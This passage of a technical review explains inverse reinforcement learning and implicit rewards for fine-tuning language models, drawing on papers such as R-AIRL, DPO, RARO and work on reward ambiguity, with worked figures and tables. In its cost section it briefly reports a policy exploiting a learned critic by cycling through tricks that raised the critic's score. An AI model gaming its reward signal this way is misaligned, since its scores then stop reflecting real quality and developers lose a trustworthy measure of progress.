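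Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name their method R-AIRL after adversarial IRL, but it changes the classifier's labels instead of using the structured discriminator. The positive class contains the expert's reasoning and any rollout whose final answer agrees with the expert's. The negative class contains the other rollouts and copies of the expert's reasoning with errors inserted, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. Even if the policy matched the expert perfectly, the classifier would still have sound reasoning to separate from corrupted reasoning, so its score would not become constant.

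They tested this change by training a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. The model solved 31 per cent of the problems when the labels recorded only who wrote each answer, and 56 per cent when they were based on agreement with the expert's final answer. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and to 0.54 once they added the corrupted examples. These results suggest that an ordinary discriminator, which only has to identify the author, can often do so by recognising style. But checking final answers against the expert's is close to using a verifier. Agreement would probably be harder to judge for replies to the student, since two good replies may share hardly a sentence.

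### Reading a reward from the policy's own scores

Inverse soft Q-learning removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It learns Q(s, a), the value of choosing action a in state s and acting well afterwards. From Q one can compute the value of a state, the policy and the reward directly:

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

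A language model already has this form. Before it outputs probabilities it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token, and these logits can serve as Q. Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this to rewrite inverse soft Q-learning as SFT with an additional term. In a common version, training maximises the average over expert tokens of

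log π(a | s) − c · (Q(s, a) − γV(s′))²

With c = 0 this is SFT. The quantity being squared is the implied reward, so a larger c keeps the rewards small and ties each state's value to the next one's. SFT leaves those values undetermined. For example, adding 10 to every logit in one state doesn't change any probability, so the SFT loss stays the same. But it raises that state's V by 10 and changes the rewards for the steps into and out of that state. With the additional term, such shifts change the loss, which is how information about later tokens affects the scores of earlier ones.

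The method needs only the expert's text, so it works on a fixed SFT dataset with no rollouts. Wulfmeier and colleagues found clear advantages over ordinary SFT, especially in keeping outputs diverse while maximising task performance. Diversity is itself useful to a developer who samples several answers and keeps the best. The developer can also choose how much training complexity to add in return for these gains, so this is probably the form of IRL that takes the fewest resources to try on an existing dataset.

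The method is less convincing as a source of reusable rewards. If we substitute log π(a | s) + V(s) for Q(s, a) and set γ = 1, the V terms cancel along the answer, except for the first and the last. The total reward of a complete answer is then its log-probability plus a constant that depends only on the question, so the reward ranks complete answers to the same question exactly as the policy does. The rewards of individual tokens may still be useful, and the cancellation is incomplete when γ is below 1. Without rollouts, the network's score for a curt reply also depends entirely on how the network generalises from good replies.

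Swamy and colleagues object to these methods for a different reason. Unlike a reward, a Q-function contains information about what the environment will do next, so the algorithm uses data to learn the environment and then has to subtract what it learned, which can add errors. If the demonstrations come from several environments that behave differently, it isn't clear that the method would recover one consistent reward. The objection matters less for plain text, whose transitions are known, than for an agent that browses the web.

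### Starting from the expert's states

Swamy and colleagues keep the reinforcement learning but make it easier. Much of the difficulty is exploration, since the learner has to find good states before it can learn what to do in them. The demonstrations already contain good states, so their algorithms start the learner in a state from an expert trajectory and let it continue from there. For a language model, a developer could give the policy the first half of an expert's reply and have it write the rest.

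They prove that the potential saving is exponential. With ordinary IRL, matching even half of the best possible return in some problems takes on the order of |A|^T interactions, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the length of the task. With resets, each iteration needs at most on the order of T³|A|²/ε² interactions, where ε is the permitted error. For 2 actions and 50 steps, |A|^T is about 10¹⁵ and T³|A|² is 500,000. Both figures describe worst cases, and neither is a practical guide for text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, |A|² alone is about 16 billion, and a model that has been through SFT doesn't explore from nothing because it already produces reasonable answers.

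Resets can bring back compounding errors. A learner that always starts from the expert's states gets less practice at recovering from its own early mistakes, so its shortfall can grow with T², as it does for cloning. It still does better than a clone in some cases, because it sees the consequences of its later choices. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a track of three rows on which the learner has to stay in the top two. The expert always keeps to the middle row, but the learner's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row. A clone copies the expert's first step, stays in the middle and occasionally slips into the bottom row for the rest of the task. A learner that tries out its own later steps learns to move up first, so that a slip only brings it back to the middle.

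Their practical algorithm, FILTER, mixes resets with ordinary starts. They tested it on simulated walking robots and on mazes, with 25 demonstrations per task. On the robots, plain cloning would have matched the expert under these conditions, so they made the task harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. FILTER found strong policies with far fewer interactions than standard IRL on four of the five tasks. Resetting half the time worked best for walking, and resetting every time worked best in the mazes, where exploration is hardest. The method requires the ability to start from any chosen state, which is easy in a simulator and trivial in text but impossible with, for example, a real car in the middle of a skid.

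### What the training costs

The table compares what each method keeps in memory and what it generates during training. PPO would add a value network to each method that uses reinforcement learning.

| Method | Networks | Rollouts | Reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | policy | none | none |
| Alternating IRL loop | policy, reference policy, reward model | new ones throughout | the reward model |
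| GAIL | policy, discriminator | new ones throughout | flat at a perfect match |
| Adversarial IRL | policy, discriminator containing f | new ones throughout | f |
| RARO | one model as policy and critic, reference policy | new ones throughout, plus the critic's reasoning | a critic that compares pairs |
| Inverse soft Q-learning on fixed data | policy | none | Q(s, a) − γV(s′) |

Fanconi and colleagues report in their appendix that their policies had between 3 and 8 billion parameters and that the reward model was always a second network of the same design. They had four A100-class GPUs but fitted each experiment onto one by storing the models at 4 bits per parameter and training only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA. At 4 bits, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 3.5 gigabytes, compared with 14 at the usual 16 bits.

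The reward model was first trained alone for 250 steps, so that its scores were informative before they were used to train the policy. The next 400 steps were adversarial, each with one policy update and three reward-model updates. The policy generated eight answers per question, and the effective batch size was 128. If that figure counts answers, the adversarial steps alone used about 51,000 rollouts. The medical and general-science questions also required extra data. A commercial model wrote a plausible but faulty chain of reasoning for each wrong option, and the science questions have up to nine wrong options each.

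RARO's critic reasons in text before it gives a verdict, so the model has to generate text twice for each reward, once to answer and once to judge. The critic then generates further judgements for its own training. Using one model in both roles saves memory and lets a single reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, train both. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question, so it needs no value network. On arithmetic puzzles, RARO took more training steps than reinforcement learning with a verifier to reach similar accuracy. Unlike a verifier, which is right from the first step, a critic has to learn to tell the answers apart before its verdicts are useful.

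Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zeng and colleagues treat as a simplified form of IRL, takes less computation than full IRL. Its reward is β times the log-ratio between the new policy and the previous one, so the reward and policy steps become a single update, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning algorithm. SPIN still has to generate answers in each round, and it has no separate reward to guide further rollouts within the round.

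Instability is harder to quantify than memory use. Cai and colleagues saw the policy cycle through a fixed set of tricks that raised the critic's score, because the critic stopped detecting old tricks as it trained on new ones. So they now draw half of the critic's training examples from a buffer of all past rollouts. Fanconi and colleagues use a similar buffer of the 50 most recent batches and also clip extreme rewards. Even so, training with a separate reward for every token was often unstable. One model solved 86 per cent of school mathematics problems when the reward came from the end of the answer, and 38 per cent when it came from every token. On poetry, RARO's rewards and validation scores fluctuated during training but generally rose.

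How much tuning this takes depends on whether the developer starts with a working recipe. On a set of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 41.3 per cent with full RARO and between 35.4 and 39.4 per cent when Cai and colleagues removed any one of five components. Removing the buffer alone eliminated the gain over SFT, which scored 35.7. The smallest drop, from using two separate models, is within the margin of error. With every component in place, RARO's exact settings mattered less, and changing the tie rewards moved validation accuracy by less than two points. R-AIRL was more sensitive, with accuracy varying by six points across different clipping limits and by five across different numbers of answers per question. A developer may therefore need only moderate tuning to use a published recipe on a similar task, but could have to repeat the search for components on a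 new kind of task.

That search needs an independent measure of quality, which is easy to overlook in planning, because developers can't tell from the training signals whether training is working. A discriminator at 50 per cent accuracy may mean that the policy matches the expert or that the discriminator has failed. Fanconi and colleagues saw learned rewards rise while accuracy on the task did not. Both teams chose which version of the model to keep by its score on held-out questions, using known correct answers or, for poetry, another language model as judge. SFT developers check held-out quality too, but they can also track the loss on held-out demonstrations, which means the same thing throughout training. A developer who has only expert replies to students would have to pay people to compare outputs, or trust a model to do it, each time they checked a run.

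## What a policy reveals about the reward behind it

A developer could avoid most of the extra work of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) if a trained policy already contained the reward. In one sense every policy does, because the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective gives the best policy for any reward, and the same equation can be solved for a reward under which a given policy is best. Whether that reward is useful depends on how well it ranks answers outside the training data, and on what the data left undetermined.

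### From reward to policy and back

For a single question x, the KL-penalised objective is a sum over all possible answers:

Σ_y π(y | x) · [ r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) ]

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the two terms in the brackets combine into one logarithm:

−β Σ_y π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) )

This would be a KL divergence multiplied by −β if the quantities π_ref · exp(r/β) added up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), turns them into a policy,

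π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π_r). The first part doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π_r.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take the logarithm of this formula and solve it for the reward:

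r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), but it is the same for all answers to one question. The difference between two answers' rewards is therefore β times the difference between their log-ratios, which a developer can compute by running both answers through π and π_ref. The first term alone, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward.

Suppose the reference policy gives the helpful reply to the student and the curt one a probability of 5 per cent each, and the trained policy gives them 20 and 0.1 per cent. At β = 1, their implicit rewards are 1.4 and −3.9. An ideal discriminator early in adversarial training gave the same two scores, but they shrank to zero as the policy came to match the expert. The reference policy stays fixed, so the log-ratio still separates the two replies after training.

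The formula works however the policy was trained. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that a policy is the KL-penalised optimum of its own implicit reward, as long as it never produces an answer that the reference policy could not. This is true of bad policies too, so having an implicit reward is not evidence that a policy has learned what the expert values. The result also means that training the reference policy on this reward with the same β only reproduces the policy the reward came from. To gain anything, the developer has to change the setup, for example by adding another term, lowering β or using the reward to rank other models' answers.

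### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues used the log-ratio formula to derive direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. The usual approach assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer y_w to answer y_l with probability

σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

It fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy by reinforcement learning. DPO replaces each reward in this expression with its log-ratio. Both answers belong to the same question, so the two β log Z(x) terms cancel, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

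−log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

In the professor's email example, y_w is the polite reply with a draft, and y_l is the curt reply advising you to say you were busy. Training raises the probability of the polite reply and lowers that of the curt one, with a larger weight the more the current implicit reward wrongly favors the curt reply. The weight is 0.88 if the curt reply's implicit reward is higher by 2, 0.5 if the two are equal, and 0.12 if the polite reply's is higher by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

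DPO needs no rollouts during training and no separate reward network, but it still learns a reward. It fits the same model of human preferences as a separate reward model does, also by maximum likelihood, so inconsistent or careless comparisons are as much of a problem for it. Only the form of the reward differs. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form loses no generality under mild assumptions, because any reward equals the log-ratio of some policy plus a constant for each question.

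In practice the two approaches can still produce different policies. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 50 per cent each and never gives the third, and the data contain only a preference for the first over the second. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can't move any probability to the third answer, because the penalty would be infinite. But the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has a probability of zero, even if the policy gives the third answer 60 per cent. The example is extreme, since real language models give every answer some probability, but it illustrates that the implicit reward of an answer nobody compared is a side effect of training on other answers.

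### Reading token rewards out of a fine-tuned model

DPO depends on comparisons, which a developer with only demonstrations doesn't have. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, instead extract a reward from an ordinary SFT model and then use it to improve that model. They start from the link between SFT and inverse soft Q-learning. With no discounting and no penalty on the size of the rewards, the two have the same objective, and each token's log-probability is

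log π_SFT(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state and V is the value of a state. If one adds these up from any token onwards, the values again cancel, except for the first. That value doesn't depend on which token the policy chooses next, so reinforcement learning on the log-probabilities has the same expected gradient as reinforcement learning on r. A developer can use them as token rewards without estimating V.

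Log-probabilities are never positive, however, so extra tokens can only lower an answer's total, and a policy trained on these totals learns to stop early. For example, a 100-token reply whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 scores −69, while a three-token reply whose tokens each have a probability of 0.1 scores −6.9, even though the expert would hardly ever write it.

To correct this, Li and colleagues subtract the log-probability that an earlier checkpoint gives the same token. The checkpoint is a copy of the model saved halfway through SFT:

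r̂(s, a) = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

This is an implicit reward for single tokens, with β = 1 and the half-trained model as the reference policy. A token has a positive reward if it became more likely during the second half of SFT. Tokens that both models predict equally well have a reward of about zero, so length alone no longer lowers the total. In one of their examples, a worker earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime. When the researchers changed 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct solution, the reward fell at the wrong digit and at the wrong final answer but hardly changed elsewhere.

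Besides removing a bias towards short answers, the subtraction removes the checkpoint's own implied reward, which contains whatever the model learned in the first half of SFT. So r̂ and r can favour different policies. In effect, reinforcement learning on r̂ pushes the model further in the direction the second half of SFT was moving it, and a KL weight of only 0.00001 does very little to limit this.

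Li and colleagues prove that the gain in r is at least the gain in r̂ minus 2H times the largest error on any token, where H is the maximum answer length. But their answers could be up to 1,024 tokens long, so even an error of 0.01 per token could cancel a gain of 20. The evidence for the method therefore comes mostly from the experiments.

They trained four base models on 100,000 questions with answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then trained them further on the same questions with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm that needs no value network. GPT-4o compared the final models' answers with the SFT models' answers. The table gives the win rates against SFT, in per cent, on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, where 50 means no improvement. SPIN is the self-play method that also trains only on demonstrations.

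| Base model | SPIN | r̂ added up and given at the end | r̂ given at every token | Token rewards without the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 53.3 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51.4 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 44.9 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 55.0 | 49.8 | 60.7 | 40.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.7 | 58.0 | 58.9 | 48.1 |

On two other benchmarks, the full method won between 57 and 67 per cent of comparisons. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, it raised scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Without the checkpoint, the models did worse than plain SFT in 11 of 12 comparisons. A checkpoint from about halfway through training worked best. According to the researchers, an earlier one makes the rewards larger and noisier, while a later one differs too little from the final model. Including an estimate of V in the reward usually lowered performance by two to seven points.

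Three of the four models still achieved most of the improvement on Arena-Hard when they received the whole reward at the end of the answer. Only Mistral clearly needed a reward for every token. This suggests that the log-ratio itself matters more than assigning credit to individual tokens.

The method takes much less compute than an adversarial loop because the reward comes from two frozen models and needs no training. But Li and colleagues used it to improve the same policy on the same questions. A developer who wants to rank other models' answers, or to add a length penalty, needs to know whether such a reward is accurate on answers unlike the demonstrations.

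### Ranking unfamiliar answers

The best evidence on that question comes from DPO. A separate reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score. Researchers can train one on the same comparisons as a DPO policy, then test how often the reward model and the policy's implicit reward each score the answer people preferred higher.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit and separate rewards using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new data from the training source, the two were about equally accurate, and the separate reward was more accurate in 52 per cent of the experiments. On data from other sources, it was more accurate in over 90 per cent, though the implicit reward's accuracy was only 3 points lower on average and 7 at most. The implicit reward also did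 worse when the researchers changed only the questions or only the model that wrote the answers.

They then used each reward to label new pairs of answers for further rounds of DPO. After the first round, a 2-billion-parameter model had a length-corrected win rate of 10.1 per cent against GPT-4. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9 per cent with labels from the separate reward model, but only to 11.1 per cent with labels from the implicit reward.

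One suggested reason was that an implicit reward is harder to learn, because the same model must also be able to write good answers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. Their implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones in 99.3 per cent of test pairs, compared with 98.0 per cent for a separate reward model, yet the policy it came from never produced a valid route.

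The log-ratio formula shows how this is possible. A policy can score every valid route at least δ above every invalid one without making valid routes more than exp(δ/β) times as likely as they were under the reference policy. If δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7. A policy that ranks every valid route above every invalid one might therefore find a valid route fewer than three times in a billion attempts, up from once under the reference policy.

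Razin and colleagues trace the problem to the wording of answers instead. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole text, so training it on one answer also changes the scores of answers with similar representations, which often have similar meanings. An implicit reward is a sum over specific tokens, and making one token more likely leaves less probability for the others. If training makes "yes" more likely as the first word of a reply, it can make "certainly" less likely, although the two mean the same.

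In their simplest test, the researchers asked models whether they agreed with various statements, and wrote four agreeing and four disagreeing replies by hand. Separate reward models and implicit rewards, both trained to prefer agreement, ranked these replies perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the separate reward models were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right about 2 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, so the implicit rewards had reversed the preference.

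They also trained six models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on larger datasets. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New comparisons from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | The same comparisons, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
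| Mathematics | New comparisons from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The third row goes against the general pattern, with the implicit reward ahead by ten points on subjects far from its training data. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The first row also differs from the results of Lin and colleagues, who found no gap on new data from the training source. In every row, the separate reward models also had a wider spread between the scores of different answers, which helps reinforcement learning make faster progress.

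A more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), tests reward models on diverse preferences in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model chose the right answer in 55 per cent of pairs, while four separate reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 62 and 70 per cent. This comparison is less controlled than the other two because the models weren't trained on the same data.

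*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) discusses implicit rewards that developers train on whole answers labeled right or wrong, then use to score unfinished ones. This training constrains only the total score for an answer, so the scores for individual tokens and unfinished answers may not be reliable.

None of these experiments tested a reward taken from a plain SFT model, which has never been trained on a bad answer. That reward is also computed from token probabilities, so it would probably be at least as sensitive to wording. This would be a problem for the student who wants two sentences, because a two-sentence reply shares few tokens with the long demonstrations. Before using an implicit reward to choose short replies or train a model to write them, a developer should at least check it against a few dozen short replies that a person has ranked.

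### Rewards that fit the same demonstrations

Even unlimited demonstrations are compatible with more than one reward, so better generalisation wouldn't solve every problem. The three replies from the earlier example have invented scores of 5 for the full 80-token reply, 4 for the good 30-token one and 1 for the curt 8-token one. Other rewards could explain the same demonstrations, depending on what the developer assumes about the expert. The table subtracts a penalty of 0.05 per token from these scores and from those other rewards.

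| Reward before the penalty | 80-token reply | 30-token reply | 8-token reply | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's own | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 30 tokens |
| The same plus 7 for every reply | 8.0 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 30 tokens |
| The same divided by 10 | −3.5 | −1.1 | −0.3 | 8 tokens |
| Zero for every reply | −4.0 | −1.5 | −0.4 | 8 tokens |
| The same with the sign reversed | −9.0 | −5.5 | −1.4 | 8 tokens |

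The second row is the constant β log Z(x), which the log-ratio formula leaves unknown. Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the question, and they prove that equivalent rewards lead to the same preferences and the same best policy under a KL penalty. Adding a length penalty doesn't change this, since the constant is still added to every reply's total. The constant also cancels when a developer picks the best of several replies to one question.

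The constant does matter when a developer compares scores from different questions. For example, a rule that keeps every training answer with a score above 3 would discard good answers to some questions and keep bad answers to others. The constant could also affect the ranking if the developer multiplied the reward by another score instead of adding the two.

### Potential shaping

Token rewards can change in many more ways without affecting behaviour. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. Potential shaping replaces the reward r(s, a) with

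r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ = 1 and a three-token answer has token rewards of 0, 0 and 4. Let the potentials be 1 at the question, 3 after one token, 2 after two tokens and 0 at the end. The shaped rewards are then 2, −1 and 2. Their total is 3, which is the original total of 4 minus the question's potential of 1. The total for any other answer to this question would also fall by exactly 1.

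Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The equation that Li and colleagues use for the log-probabilities of an SFT model is an example of this shaping, with V as the potential.

For complete answers, shaping only adds a constant to the total reward for each question, so it remains just as harmless if a developer adds a length penalty or any other term in the same environment. This requires every finished answer to have the same potential, normally zero. In text, a finished state contains the whole answer, so if potentials could differ there, the "shaping" could favour any answer over any other.

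Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, summarise results showing that an expert's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping, provided the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus of known size and the policy is known exactly. The remaining ambiguity doesn't matter in the same environment, but it can cause problems when the environment changes, because the potentials may no longer cancel.

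### Scale and the zero reward

In practice nobody knows the size of the expert's bonus or penalty. The demonstrations fix only the ratio r/β, so the scale of the recovered reward depends on the β the developer chose (third row of the table). DPO has the same convention. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) says that β "maps policy log ratios to implicit reward units."

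A recovered reward measures how consistently the expert chooses, not how much the choice matters. An expert who includes a draft email in 90 per cent of replies might think drafts are very important but choose carelessly, or think they are slightly better and choose carefully, and the recovered reward would be the same. To set a length penalty, the developer needs to know how much loss of quality is acceptable for each token saved, which demonstrations alone don't show. The developer can find this out by trying several penalties and asking people to judge the results.

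The zero reward in the fourth row fits any behaviour if the developer assumes only that the expert is optimal. The maximum-entropy assumption rules it out, but methods that avoid assumptions about the expert's mistakes still have this problem.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) describe one such method. They search all rewards that fit the demonstrations, but note that a solver may return a constant reward simply because of how it breaks ties. They therefore choose the reward with the largest gap between the demonstrators and a policy known to be much worse, such as a language model before fine-tuning. They also fix the scale by requiring all rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. This makes the calculations well defined, but the units still have no connection to the price of a token.

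### An expert who makes unknown mistakes

The demonstrations can't rule out the reversed reward in the last row, absurd as it seems. An expert who always picks the answer with the highest reward r behaves exactly like one who always picks the answer with the lowest −r. An expert who writes from habit and doesn't care about the answers could also produce the same ones. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how they go wrong in pursuing it, and that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

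The choice between these explanations has no effect if the developer only imitates the expert. It matters once the developer adds a length penalty, because the expert's own reward then produces the good short reply and the other two produce the curt one. Partial mistakes are a more realistic concern than an expert who always chooses the worst answer, which few developers would consider. If the expert puts an unnecessary apology in every reply, the maximum-entropy model will give apologies a high reward, and a length penalty will then cut useful advice before it cuts the apology.

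Kim and colleagues tested an extreme version of this with language models that had to call arithmetic tools. Each of five demonstrators knew how to use only one of the five tools and made a dummy call in place of the other four, so with all five in the data, the wrong call was the most common one for every tool. A reward fitted by the maximum-entropy method rated the correct sequence of calls above a nearly correct one only 32 per cent of the time, averaged over datasets with one to five demonstrators. A constant reward would have scored 50 per cent.

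The paper's own method averaged 70 per cent, rising from 64 per cent with one demonstrator to 75 per cent with five. For each demonstrator, it takes as input an upper limit on how far that person falls short of the best possible return, and it keeps only the rewards consistent with all the limits. Adding demonstrators can shrink this set of rewards but never enlarge it. If the demonstrators cover enough different situations, the set can come close to the set of rewards that fit an ideal expert, even when none of them is nearly ideal.

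When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while watching performance on held-out data. Doing this for the replies to the student would again require people to judge them.

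## Whether the reward step produces a better policy

Most of these ambiguities matter little to a developer who only wants better answers to the same kinds of question, because many different rewards lead to the same policy. IRL is worth using for them only if it produces a better policy than SFT does. It isn't obvious how it could, since IRL computes the reward from the same demonstrations that SFT trains on directly.

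### Why a detour through a reward should gain nothing

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) states the puzzle using the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Anything computed from a dataset contains no more information about the dataset's source than the dataset itself does. A reward fitted to 3,000 expert replies therefore can't contain any information about the expert that the replies don't. Rollouts don't add any either, because the policy generates them and the reward scores them without further input from the expert.

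They also prove that, under ideal conditions, both methods produce the same policy. Suppose every reward in the reward class is the total log-probability of some policy in the policy class, and every policy has such a reward. When the data are comparisons, the best-fitting reward is then the log-probability of the best-fitting policy. Maximising that reward plus an entropy bonus gives the same policy as fitting one directly.

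For demonstrations, they prove a similar result about a variant of SPIN, the self-play method that raises the probability of expert answers and lowers that of the policy's own. If the loss is linear, lowering the probability of the policy's own answers has no effect on average. For example, suppose a policy gives two possible answers probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. Moving a tiny amount of probability δ from the second to the first changes their log-probabilities by δ/0.8 and −δ/0.2. Weighted by how often the policy produces each answer, the average change is 0.8(δ/0.8) − 0.2(δ/0.2) = 0. The expected update is therefore exactly the SFT update, and the rollouts add only computation and noise.

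### Judging can be easier than producing

Swamy and colleagues think the reward helps when judging an answer is simpler to learn than producing one. For example, a puzzle might ask for an expression that uses 19, 11, 48 and 6 once each and equals 24. Checking that 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) works takes seconds, but finding it means searching through many combinations. A learner might pick up the short checking rule from a few examples, then use reinforcement learning for the search.

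The additional help comes from an assumption, so it doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality. In the formulation of Zeng and colleagues, IRL allows only policies that are optimal for some reward. If training tends to find simple rewards, only policies that are optimal for a simple reward remain. That rules out many policies that fit the demonstrations by accident. This restriction should help when the expert is pursuing something simple, and could hurt otherwise.

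Ng and Russell's early argument for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) relied on there being far fewer possible rewards than policies, which is no longer true when the reward model is as large as the policy. Swamy and colleagues reply that large networks often need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they can represent both.

A policy's implicit reward doesn't offer the same shortcut. Checking that a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall is easier than producing the route, which requires choosing the right turn at every junction. A language model's token scores are like those turns, because each has to account for everything that could follow. An implicit reward can be computed from a policy by taking a logarithm, but getting a policy from a reward requires reinforcement learning. A developer who fits the policy first has therefore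 already faced the harder learning problem.

### Tests on summaries

To test the explanation, Swamy and colleagues trained models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using people's comparisons of pairs of summaries. They trained some models directly on the comparisons with DPO. For the others, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest. The optimiser and its settings stayed the same, so only the training pairs differed.

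When GPT-4o judged the summaries, models trained with a reward model had a win rate about 10 to 12 points higher than models trained directly on the comparisons. The gap was this large whatever share of the comparisons the researchers used. A round of training with the reward model also improved models that had already finished direct training on the same comparisons.

The results didn't support several other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, which suggests that rollouts don't help simply by giving the optimiser more examples. The advantage also persisted when every summary in the comparisons came from a single model, so it didn't depend on the variety of the human data. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging a summary is fairly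 simple.

The explanation also predicts that the gain should vanish when producing a summary is about as easy as judging it, and the researchers tested two such cases. In the first, summaries were only two words long, which left little to plan, and the reward model improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. In the second, they replaced human judgement with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary written by a person. Judging by this measure requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it could copy it. The reward model brought no improvement in this case.

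The gain should also disappear with unlimited data, because the demonstrations or comparisons would then determine the right policy everywhere. The steady gap suggests that these datasets were far too small to do that.

The results of both tests could have other explanations. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. A reward model that has never seen the reference for a new post can't predict ROUGE-L well, and a poor reward wouldn't help, whatever the reason that rewards usually do. More importantly for a developer with only demonstrations, these experiments used comparisons, which include worse answers as well as better ones. Swamy and colleagues argue that their reasoning also applies to SFT and IRL, but their experiments don't test this.

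Theory offers some further support for the reward step. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) derives two error rates. As *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) states them, the shortfall from cloning varied expert solutions shrinks no faster than 1/√n with n demonstrations, while the error of a learned verifier shrinks like 1/n. Going from 100 demonstrations to 10,000 would divide the first by at most 10 and the second by about 100. However, the verifier learns from rewards attached to the solutions, which plain demonstrations don't have. The lower bound for cloning also depends on how much the expert's solutions vary, and disappears if they don't vary. This agrees with Foster and colleagues, whose guarantee for cloning improves at the faster 1/n rate when the expert is deterministic.

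### When imitation has the better guarantee

Piot and colleagues compared the two routes in small decision problems where they could compute the best policy exactly. Their theorem concerns a clone that learns by classification, predicting the expert's action in each state. Its expected shortfall in total discounted reward is at most

2C‖R‖ε / (1 − γ)²

where

- ε is the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's, over the states in the demonstrations;
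- ‖R‖ is the largest size of any single reward;
- C measures the mismatch between the states in the demonstrations and those the expert goes on to visit. It equals 1 if the demonstrated states follow the expert's long-run distribution.

At γ = 0.99, a task has an effective length of 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, total returns lie between −100 and 100, so one wrong action can lower the return by at most 200. With ε = 0.01, the discounted number of disagreements along the expert's path is 0.01 × 100 = 1. With C = 1, the bound is then 200, which is uninformative because no policy could do worse. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 20, or a tenth of the full range. The bound grows with the square of the effective length, as Ross and Bagnell's bound does with T.

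For comparison, they used the only bound they knew of for an IRL method, SCIRL. This method fits a reward built from weighted features without solving a reinforcement learning problem at every step. Its bound is

C_f / (1 − γ) · ( 2‖R_C‖ε / (1 − γ) + ε_Q )

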